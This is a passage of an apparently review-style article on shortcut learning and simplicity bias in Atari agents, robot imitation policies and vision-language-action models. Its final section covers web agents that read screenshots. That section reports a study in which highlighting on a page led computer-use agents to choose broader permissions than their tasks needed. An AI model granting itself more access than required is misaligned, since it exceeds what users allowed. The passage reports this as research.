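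Changes to the game itself were much more damaging. In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a river, and the masks remove the river from the image. The masked agents still matched the greyscale agent in the ordinary game, apparently because they had learned the river's course through repeated play. When the river became straight, the masked agents lost about two thirds of their score, while the greyscale agent lost 15 per cent. Hiding the river had led the agents to rely on a different shortcut, a memorised route.

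### Why did the masked agents follow the ball?

The Pong results are the most relevant to simplicity bias. Blüml and colleagues explain them by citing Hermann and colleagues, whose work they summarise as showing that agents rely on the simplest decodable feature rather than the most discriminative one. On their account, the masks and the locality of convolution together made the ball the easier feature to use, because it is the object that touches the agent's paddle.

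The test with an invisible opponent comes close to measuring reliance on the opponent's paddle, since it hides the paddle without changing the play. The masked agents still won 21–0, so they didn't need to see the opponent. Results were less consistent with the frozen opponent. Agents with class masks scored only 8, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for binary masks ran from −2 to 20. The opponent's paddle may still mislead some of these agents when they can see it. A frozen opponent may also return the ball along unfamiliar paths, which would lower the score of an agent that followed only the ball.

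The explanation is less certain than the result. The greyscale agent also had a convolutional network, so locality can't be enough to explain the difference. The masks keep both the ball and the opponent in the picture, and the researchers didn't measure whether either became easier to decode. An agent trained on ordinary images with C51, a relative of DQN, also did well against the frozen opponent, scoring 18 compared with 21 in the ordinary game. But when the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, C51's score fell from 11 against the ordinary opponent to 1 against the frozen one, while the planes agent's score fell only from 19 to 17.

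Outside Pong, the study provides scores but no comparable test of a single feature.

### Selecting ten patches

Masks require someone to decide in advance what counts as an object. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, instead built AttentionAgent, which learns which parts of the image to keep. It shrinks each image to 96 by 96 pixels and takes a 7-by-7 patch every 4 pixels, which gives 23 × 23 = 529 overlapping patches. Each patch contains 147 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. If X is the table of all the patches, the agent computes

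A = softmax((XW_k)(XW_q)ᵀ / √147).

The learned matrices W_k and W_q reduce each patch to four numbers. The softmax turns each row of A into positive weights that add up to 1, with one weight for each of the 529 patches. The agent adds up each patch's weights across all rows and keeps the ten patches with the highest totals.

It then discards what those patches look like. A small network with memory chooses the action using only the 20 coordinates of their centres. The whole agent has 3,667 learned parameters, compared with about 446,000 in the PPO baseline. Gradient descent can't easily train a step that keeps ten patches and drops the rest, so the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many sets of weights and moves towards those that score best.

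In a driving game, AttentionAgent averaged 914 points. It scored 866 when the road and grass changed colour, 900 with black bars at the sides of the screen and 898 with a red blob in view. The PPO agent averaged 865 in the original game and 505, 615 and 855 under the same three changes. In a Doom scenario where the player dodges fireballs, AttentionAgent went from 1,125 to 1,120 with a new floor texture. An agent whose encoder had learned to reconstruct whole images dropped from 959 to 218 with the same change.

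The part of AttentionAgent that chooses the action receives no colour or texture information, but colour and texture still affect which patches get the most votes. When Tang and colleagues drew a second, differently coloured lane beside the road, the agent crossed over and drove on it. It also failed when videos replaced the grass, and it scored −58 when random noise replaced it.

Agents trained on the noisy version from the start selected only patches of noise. With ten patches they still averaged 577 points, presumably because the positions of the noise indicated where the road was not. Interpreting the selected patches therefore requires some of the caution needed for saliency maps. The patches show exactly which positions the controller received, but not why a patch was selected or how the controller used its position.

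The main tests measured only scores. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes suited an attention-based agent and that they didn't alter the objects of interest. For example, changing the road markings while keeping the road's edges would have shown more about which feature the vote depended on.

### A learned query for a robot's camera

Many robot policies use an encoder pretrained on a large collection of images. These encoders describe much of the scene, including things that don't matter to the task, and the usual method condenses the whole image into one list of numbers. A new object on the table can change that list even if the robot should act as before.

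Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, left the encoder unchanged and replaced the way the policy condenses its output. Their method, AFA, learns a query q, a list of numbers that it compares with the features of every part of the image. If F contains one row of features for each part, the summary is

softmax(q(FW_K)ᵀ / √d) FW_V,

where W_K and W_V are learned matrices and d is the length of the query. Parts that match the query count for more in the resulting average.

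Suppose an image has ten parts, one with a match score of 4 and nine with a score of 0. The first receives 86 per cent of the weight and each of the others 1.6 per cent. In a plain average each would receive 10 per cent, so a change in one background part would affect the summary about six times as much as it does with attention. This protection disappears if the new object matches the query.

The researchers tested AFA with 14 encoders on ten simulated tasks, giving the policy 25 demonstrations of each. In familiar scenes, AFA raised average success only from 63.1 to 66.4 per cent. When they changed the lighting or the tabletop, AFA was the best method for all but three encoders and tripled the success rate for some. They also tested a real robot arm on putting a small box in a can. In familiar scenes, the arm succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time without AFA and 85 per cent with it. With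 up to seven distracting objects on the table, AFA raised its success rate from 17.5 to 75 per cent.

Tsagkas and colleagues also found that, across the transformer encoders, success in altered scenes had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of attention on the robot and relevant objects, and −0.87 with the attention's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads. These correlations are more informative than success rates alone, but they don't measure reliance. The comparison covers only seven transformers, with and without AFA, and the encoders differ in many other ways.

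The experiment also didn't make the policy choose between two predictive features. The demonstrations for the box task contained no distracting objects, so the policy couldn't have learned to act on them. The failures probably came from unfamiliar input that disrupted the summary, as with the plain black backgrounds in KAGE-Bench. AFA reduces that disruption, which is useful even if simplicity bias didn't cause it.

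### Local detail against meaning

AFA reads the encoder's last layer, where the features contain the most information about what is in the image but the least about exactly where it is. In *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) examined this trade-off in ResNet-18, which has four main stages. The table shows how each stage represents a 76-by-76-pixel image.

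| Stage | Grid of features | Largest area that can affect one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 × 19 | 43 × 43 pixels |
| 2 | 10 × 10 | 99 × 99 pixels |
| 3 | 5 × 5 | 211 × 211 pixels |
| 4 | 3 × 3 | 435 × 435 pixels |

The last stage represents the whole image with nine grid cells, so the tip of a spoon shares a cell with everything else in a region about 25 pixels wide. An early stage keeps the tip separate, but its features are closer to edges and simple patterns than to recognised objects. These early features aren't strictly local either, because the area that can affect a feature is already larger than the image at stage 2.

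Their method, FocusPool, reads stage 2 and adapts its query to what the robot is doing. The first query is

q₀ = (1 + γ(p)) ⊙ z₀ + β(p),

where p describes the position of the robot's hand and its gripper, z₀ is a learned list of numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The linear functions γ and β are also learned. FocusPool uses this query to gather features from the image, adjusts the query in light of what it gathered, and repeats the process, for three passes in total. Its focus can therefore move from a block to the place where the block belongs as the task progresses. Early in training, an extra term in the loss also nudges attention towards the next important position of the hand, then fades to zero.

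On six simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, FocusPool succeeded 52.7 per cent of the time and AFA 36.0 per cent. However, the comparison tested AFA outside the setting it was designed for. Wang and colleagues had to retrain AFA's encoder because success was close to zero with the encoder frozen, and the tests measured learning from few demonstrations instead of robustness to altered scenes.

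FocusPool did best at the first two stages, while AFA and the other pooling methods did best at later ones, so reading an earlier stage was not enough by itself. Removing either the robot's state or the repeated adjustment lowered FocusPool's success by 6 to 8 percentage points. The early nudge can't explain FocusPool's advantage over AFA, since adding it to AFA lowered AFA's success to 33.3 per cent.

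On a real robot, FocusPool averaged 80 per cent success over three tasks, against 56.7 per cent for the best alternative, which crops the image around a predicted point. In the task with the smallest parts, building a giraffe from blocks, reading stage 1 gave 70 per cent success and reading stage 2 gave 65. This fits the idea that small parts need finer detail, but with 20 attempts each, the difference is one attempt.

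Wang and colleagues report success rates and pictures of where the attention fell, but they didn't alter individual features to measure how much the policy relied on them. Their evidence is more direct about how available the useful features were. FocusPool needed about half as many demonstrations to match the cropping method, which suggests that these features were simpler for it in the compression account's sense. Wang and colleagues also suspect that policies rely on the robot's own state when the scenes vary little. The state would be an easy feature from outside the image, but they didn't test this by withholding it.

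### Strengthening the bias towards smooth functions

Masks and attention change which parts of an image an agent can easily use. SimBa, the architecture that Lee and colleagues designed, strengthens the preference for simple functions instead. Their frequency score for untrained networks uses 90,000 combinations of two inputs, each ranging from −100 to 100. The complexity of the resulting output is

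c = Σ k · f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the strength of frequency k. The simplicity score is the average of 1/c over 100 sets of random weights. If an output has a strength of 9 at frequency 1 and a strength of 1 at frequency 10, c is 1.9 and 1/c is 0.53. With the strengths reversed, c is 9.1 and 1/c is 0.11.

Two parts of SimBa raise this score. Residual connections carry the input forward unchanged and let each block add a correction, so the network can stay close to linear. Layer normalisation keeps the internal numbers on a consistent scale. A third part rescales every input using its running mean and standard deviation.

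The researchers tested the design on simulated humanoids and dogs learning to move. Compared with a standard network, residual connections alone added 50 points of average return, layer normalisation alone added 150, and the full design added 550. Enlarging the standard network from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters made it perform worse, whereas SimBa kept improving as it grew. This may be because a large network can overfit the limited experience an agent has collected, and a bias towards smooth functions limits that overfitting.

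The simplicity score and the return had a correlation of 0.54 across 12 architectures and 0.79 among those that rescaled their inputs. Removing the rescaling raised the simplicity score but greatly reduced the return. Lee and colleagues suspect that their evenly spaced test inputs fail to capture what rescaling does. SimBa also kept more of the network's units active during training, so smoothness may not be the only reason it learned better.

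None of this work measured reliance on visual features. The agents in the movement tasks received lists of measurements instead of images, and Lee and colleagues leave vision to future work. Rescaling could even weaken a preference for easy features. In the earlier model with two weights, one feature was four times as large as the other, so it dominated the prediction. Dividing each input by its standard deviation would make the features the same size, and gradient descent would then weight them equally. With images, rescaling each pixel wouldn't remove the advantage of an object that covers more pixels.

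### When the bias is unwanted

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks where a preference for simple functions does harm. They altered this preference by changing the network's activation function. Their method trains a network with one activation function, tests the network on held-out data, adjusts the function and starts again with new weights. The function can take almost any shape because the method sets its value at about 50 points and joins them with straight lines.

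They measure complexity by following the network's output along a straight line between two training examples and adding up its rises and falls. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, and one that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again scores 3.

The standard bias suited image classification, where the learned functions were barely better than ReLU and often resembled GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. It was less suitable when networks had to output the class number as a quantity. On photographs of house numbers, a learned function raised accuracy on this version of the task from 42.9 to 54.1 per cent. Many tabular datasets required sharper functions, since a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Teney and colleagues also mention reinforcement learning studies that found the usual preference for low frequencies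 unhelpful.

This is consistent with SimBa's results. How much smoothness helps depends on how smooth the right function is, and even among the tabular datasets, accuracy peaked at different levels of complexity. A strong simplicity bias may suit smooth control of a body. The SimBa agents also faced the same tasks in testing as in training, so they never encountered a feature that had been useful in training but was misleading in testing.

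Smoothness and the choice of feature can also vary separately. In Pong, "move towards the height of the ball" and "move towards the height of the opponent's paddle" are equally smooth functions of the objects' positions, so a stronger preference for smooth functions doesn't favour the ball. When the intended feature requires a more complicated function than the shortcut, the same preference favours the shortcut. Part of the confusion comes from measuring the bias in different ways. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* lists earlier measures that include the difference in accuracy between misleading and reliable features, which a frequency score doesn't measure.

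Teney and colleagues did measure reliance in one experiment, using digit-and-photograph images like those of Shah and colleagues. In training, both halves of the image predicted the label. In each of two test sets, one half still predicted it and the other showed a random class. A fully connected ReLU network relied on the digit, and when only the photograph predicted the label, its accuracy was 10 per cent, as expected from guessing. With one learned activation function, the network relied more on the photograph, while with another it still relied on the digit.

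The shift required validation images in which only the photograph was informative, so the researchers had to know which feature they wanted the network to use. It also depended on stopping training early, because with enough further training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit.

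## Robot policies learned from demonstrations

Robots need a great many attempts to learn by trial and error, so researchers often train their policies on recordings of someone performing the task. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, in which the policy learns to predict the recorded action from what the robot observed at that moment. This is supervised learning with actions as the labels.

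A feature helps a policy cloned from demonstrations if it predicts what the demonstrator did, even if the demonstrator wasn't responding to it, whereas a feature helps an agent trained by reward if acting on it earns more reward. The recordings also contain only situations that the demonstrator reached, but the policy's own actions can lead it into others.

### When an effect looks like a cause

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings well and is useless on the road.

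As an invented example, suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each, and the light lags one frame behind the brake. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, so it is right in 98 per cent of frames. A policy that brakes for pedestrians and is right in 97 per cent of frames scores lower on the recording. But if the light is off at the start of a drive, a policy that follows the light rule will never brake.

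de Haan and colleagues tested this in three Atari games, including Pong, by drawing a symbol on the screen that showed the previous action. Policies trained with the symbol needed many more demonstrations to score as well as policies trained without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the symbol predicted the expert's actions on new recordings better, yet it played worse. They also cite a driving study in which giving a policy the car's past positions improved its predictions but roughly doubled its collisions, from 3.4 to 6.5.

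The symbol was probably easy to use, since it always appeared in the same place, but it also improved the predictions. Any learner trained only to predict the expert's actions would have used it. The training objective rewarded the wrong feature, so this kind of causal confusion isn't evidence that policies use easy features over more predictive ones.

Their remedy needs information from outside the recordings. For Pong, they compressed each image into 30 numbers and trained one policy that could act with any subset of them hidden. They then let it play with different subsets and used the scores to estimate which numbers helped. In Pong and one other game, this raised the score to that of a similar policy trained without the symbol.

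### How a dataset ties tasks to scenes

Large robot datasets usually combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, furniture and tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes. The researchers instructed three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its sub-datasets. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task found only in a different sub-dataset.

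They measured the diversity of each sub-dataset as

S = 1 / E[exp(−t‖u − v‖²)],

where u and v are lists of features that pretrained encoders compute from two randomly chosen images, each scaled to length 1. The average E runs over pairs of images, and t was 20 in the main comparison. Two images at a distance of 0.1 contribute 0.82 to the average and two at a distance of 0.5 contribute only 0.007, so the score is high when near-duplicates are rare. Applying the same formula to pairs from different sub-datasets gives their disparity. The robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than ordinary image collections, and they formed separate clusters with little overlap, which the researchers call fragmentation.

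Suppose that two equally large sub-datasets share no tasks and no camera viewpoints, and that task and viewpoint vary independently within each. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an episode belongs to, which is one bit of information about the task. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average entropy of task and viewpoint, meaning the number of bits needed to specify each. The result is

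4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of task and viewpoint within the two sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the ratio is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the ratio is 1/3.

The ratio combines two effects. Adding tasks lowers it and makes the viewpoint less predictive, because the viewpoint narrows eight tasks to four but can't identify which of the four is correct. Adding viewpoints also lowers the ratio, but each viewpoint still identifies its sub-dataset perfectly. If a policy then relies less on viewpoint, it is probably because viewpoint has become harder to use.

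The researchers varied both in a simulator with a robot arm. Each of two sub-datasets paired its own range of viewpoints with its own object positions, and the test swapped the pairings. One of the three policies, Diffusion Policy, received only images. The other two, MiniVLA and π0, were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a pretrained model of images and text and also receive a written instruction. Greater variety within the sub-datasets generally reduced shortcut use, although more object positions didn't help Diffusion Policy.

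Bringing the two viewpoint ranges closer together also helped. As long as the ranges don't overlap, the viewpoint stays exactly as predictive, so the improvement is evidence that how easy a feature is to learn affects whether the policy uses it. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks first learn features that vary over a larger distance, much as the two-weight model favoured the feature with the larger scale.

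How well the viewpoint predicted the task also mattered. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten, one for each task, MiniVLA's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero. The extra viewpoints made the images more varied, but they also made the shortcut more predictive. If the ten tasks were equally common, two viewpoints supplied one bit of information about the task, while ten supplied all 3.3 bits needed to identify it.

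In a test with a real arm, π0 was fine-tuned on recordings of two objects, each from a different viewpoint. When the viewpoints were swapped, the policy succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and people watching it rated its shortcut use at 0.6 out of 1. Adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75 per cent and lowered the shortcut score to 0. Generating artificial images from the missing viewpoints raised success to 55 per cent and lowered the score to 0.15. With the third object added, the first two were still linked to their viewpoints, but viewpoint alone no longer determined the task, while the instruction still did. In this case, making the instruction more predictive than the viewpoint was enough to stop the observed shortcut use.

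### Policies that ignore the instruction

If each scene in the demonstrations comes with only one task, a VLA can work out what to do without reading the instruction. *APT* (2026) puts a limit on what the policy loses by this. For an action a, an instruction ℓ and an image v,

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is how much the instruction improves the prediction of the action when the policy already has the image. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If a scene comes with one instruction 99 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, the right side is 0.08 bits, so ignoring the instruction raises the prediction loss by at most 0.08 bits per action.

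*APT* argues that training therefore favours a policy that uses only the image, because that policy is simpler. The inequality shows only that ignoring the other input adds little to the training loss, which doesn't prove that training favours doing so. Imperfect training may not correct such a small error, as in the mazes where two goals differed in only 1 per cent of levels.

Training a policy with instructions can improve its success rate only slightly. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a vision-language-action model trained without any instructions succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for one trained with them. This comparison measures how well the scene predicts the action, and it doesn't show that the model trained with instructions didn't use them.

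Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, directly measured how much VLAs rely on camera viewpoint. They trained the models on two tasks, each with its own viewpoint, then gave them the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other. When the viewpoints differed most, π0 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint 99 per cent of the time. SmolVLA, a smaller model, never did, although it completed the instructed task only 10 per cent of the time. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained image-and-text component with an earlier version made it follow the viewpoint 45 per cent of the time. The viewpoint was equally predictive for all these models, so the differences must come from the models and their earlier training.

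To see where the shortcut arises inside a network, they compared its internal state h in a swapped test with its average state in each of the two training situations. Their score is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖,

where c_task is the average state for the situation with the same instruction and c_cue the one for the situation with the same viewpoint. A positive score means that h is closer to the state that matches the viewpoint. The score closely tracked shortcut rates across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference. Blocking the flow of information from the image at different layers showed that the image pushes the state towards the shortcut early on. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to pull it back, while in models prone to the shortcut this correction was weak or absent.

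Their training change, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that learns to identify the task from the image features alone, while the part of the network that produces those features learns to make it fail. The table shows averages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing, for the viewpoints that differed most. SmolVLA-V1 is the version with the earlier pretrained part.

| Model | Right task, swapped viewpoint | Followed viewpoint | Right task, familiar viewpoint |
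|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The average for π0.5, a successor to π0, combines two runs that largely lost the shortcut with a third that still followed the viewpoint about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the scrubbing strength for each model by testing one run on the swapped pairings, so the gains may be smaller where a designer can't test for the shortcut in advance.

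After training, a linear readout could still identify the task from the image features, so Gerigk and colleagues conclude that scrubbing doesn't delete this information. Because the features keep changing during training, they are an unreliable basis for choosing actions, and the policy learns to use the instruction, which stays the same. On this explanation, the method works by making the shortcut harder to use while leaving it just as predictive in the demonstrations.

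A test on a real robot gives further evidence that policies favour easy features. The robot had to place a cup on the left or right, and in training the cup's colour always matched the side. When the instructions were swapped, SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour in 7 of 40 trials. When the demonstrations for one side also had a blue towel in the background, it followed the visual cues in all 40. The cup's colour already predicted the side perfectly, so the towel couldn't have made the scene more predictive, but it did make the two scenes look much more different. However, the comparison rests on only one training run per condition.

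### Reading the instruction without looking

A policy can also rely too heavily on its instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs, first by swapping the requested object with another, then by leaving the scene unchanged and asking for a different object. Three models kept going to the place that was correct for the original scene, whatever the instruction. The other three (π0, a variant of it, and π0.5) mostly went to where the named object had been in training.

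These three models use a shortcut that links an object's name to a location. The name perfectly predicted the location in the demonstrations, so this is at most another case for the weak claim. Remembering a location may well be easier than finding an object in an image, but the study didn't measure that.

The instruction can affect π0.5's action directly, or it can first affect how the model processes the image. When the object was moved, π0.5 reached it in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the visual route reduced the number of successful episodes to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. The model had therefore learned a visual route that was sufficient for the familiar task, but the remembered location usually outweighed it when the two conflicted.

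Zhang and colleagues used this to correct the model without retraining it. At each step in generating a movement, they compute each route's contribution, then strengthen the one that passes through the image and subtract the direct one. With this correction, the arm reached the object in 52.6 per cent of episodes on a wider set of moved-object tests, up from 22.0 per cent. Removing information from the image features would be the wrong fix for this failure, because the policy needs to use the image more.

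### Making shape easier to learn

Designers can also try to make the intended feature more available. Bernardy, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Policy Encoders with a Shape Teacher*, did this for shape. Their teacher is a network pretrained on three-dimensional point clouds. While the policy learns to imitate demonstrations, an extra term in the loss pushes its features for each patch of an object towards the teacher's features for the same part:

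L = L_imitation + λ · (1 − cosine similarity).

The full version gives more weight to patches that contain more of the object. The teacher is needed only during training, and the finished policy works from ordinary images. Attention pooling, by contrast, changes how the policy reads its encoder's output.

To check the effect, they took patches from objects and found the most similar patch elsewhere. In policies trained from scratch, the share of matches on a different object of similar shape rose from 10.7 to 36.4 per cent. For example, the neck of one bottle might now match the neck of another. Matches on the same object fell from 17.8 to 1.3 per cent, and 62.2 per cent of matches were still on something unrelated.

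The demonstrations didn't change, so shape was no more predictive than before. The matches suggest that shape became easier to extract, but they describe the encoder and don't show what the policy relies on. When the target was partly hidden, the aligned policy lost less of its success than the ordinary policy on one set of tasks and about as much on the other.

The aligned policies learned faster. After 100 passes through the data, success on one set of tasks was 53 per cent with the shape teacher and 10 per cent without it. But success was 75 per cent with a general-purpose image encoder as the teacher, so the gain may come more from having a good teacher than from shape. A cue-conflict test would help show whether the policies rely on shape or colour. For example, a policy could be asked for a bottle and offered a box in the bottle's colours and a bottle in the box's colours.

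### Surfaces in navigation

A policy can become tied to a scene even without imitation. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, used reward to train agents to find an object, such as a bed, in a simulated house. They compared eight kinds of agent, three of which learn a model of how the house responds to their actions. They trained each agent in one house, then tested it in altered versions with the same floor plan, goal and starting points.

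New materials on the walls, floors and ceilings reduced average success from 94 to 66 per cent. Changes to lighting, sky, clutter or other objects left it at 89 per cent or more. Even for the best agent, which combined planning with a frozen pretrained encoder, success fell from 99 to 83 per cent when everything changed at once.

Surfaces fill most of the view, which probably makes them easy to use. They were also predictive, because the house and the goal's location never changed in training, and an agent could tell exactly where it was from a particular wallpaper. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that losing these position cues may explain part of the drop. Unfamiliar materials may also have disrupted the encoder, as new backgrounds did in KAGE-Bench. The loss ranged from 9 to 58 points across houses, and each house had only one set of new materials.

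Replacing the goal with another object of the same type cut the success of PPO agents that learned their own encoder from 94 to 58 per cent, even though it changed few pixels and shifted the overall distribution of colours by only about one grey level out of 255. New lighting shifted the colours about five times as much and didn't reduce their success, so the size of a visual change alone doesn't explain which features the agents used. They had apparently learned to recognise one particular bed or fridge, which identified the goal perfectly in training because they had never seen another.

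### Agents that read screenshots

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and choosing where to click. They build on models trained on huge and mostly undisclosed datasets, so nobody outside the developers can tell how predictive a button's colour or position was in the training data. Experiments can show which features influence these agents, but not whether the agents favoured an easier feature over a more predictive one.

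*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) changed the appearance of one item on copies of shopping, travel and news pages, with 50 trials per version. A coloured background raised the item's share of clicks by an average of 11.7 percentage points across four agents. Enlarging the item also increased its clicks and moving it down the page reduced them, but text colour and font had little consistent effect. Clicking another item wasn't a mistake in this test, so the result shows at most that appearance can decide which acceptable option an agent clicks.

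*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that shopping agents strongly favoured certain positions on a page. Position still mattered when the agents received the products as a text list without images, so the effect may not be visual.

When the instruction names a target, appearance seems to matter less. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) restyled web pages and shuffled their elements, which lowered the accuracy of three models by at most 2.8 points on average. Describing the target by its position, as in "the button above the email field", lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 points. This larger drop is a weakness in spatial reasoning rather than a preference for an easier feature, because the instruction no longer contained the target's label.

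*Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative test because its tasks have a correct answer. Each task required a permission, such as access to one photo, and agents could choose the minimum permission, a broader one or a refusal. With neutral styling, three models correctly chose the minimum 82, 72 and 88 per cent of the time. When the page highlighted the broader permission without changing the wording, the figures fell to 40, 20 and 64 per cent.

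Highlighting the refusal changed the share of correct choices by no more than 6 percentage points, though one model then completed 70 per cent of its tasks instead of 92. Highlighting therefore had the most effect when the highlighted option would also complete the task. Real websites often highlight the button that lets the user continue, so the models may have learned that highlighting is a good guide to the right choice. Fine-tuning a model on pages where highlighting is unrelated to the right choice, and varying the strength of the highlighting, would help to distinguish that habit from a preference for whatever is easiest to see.
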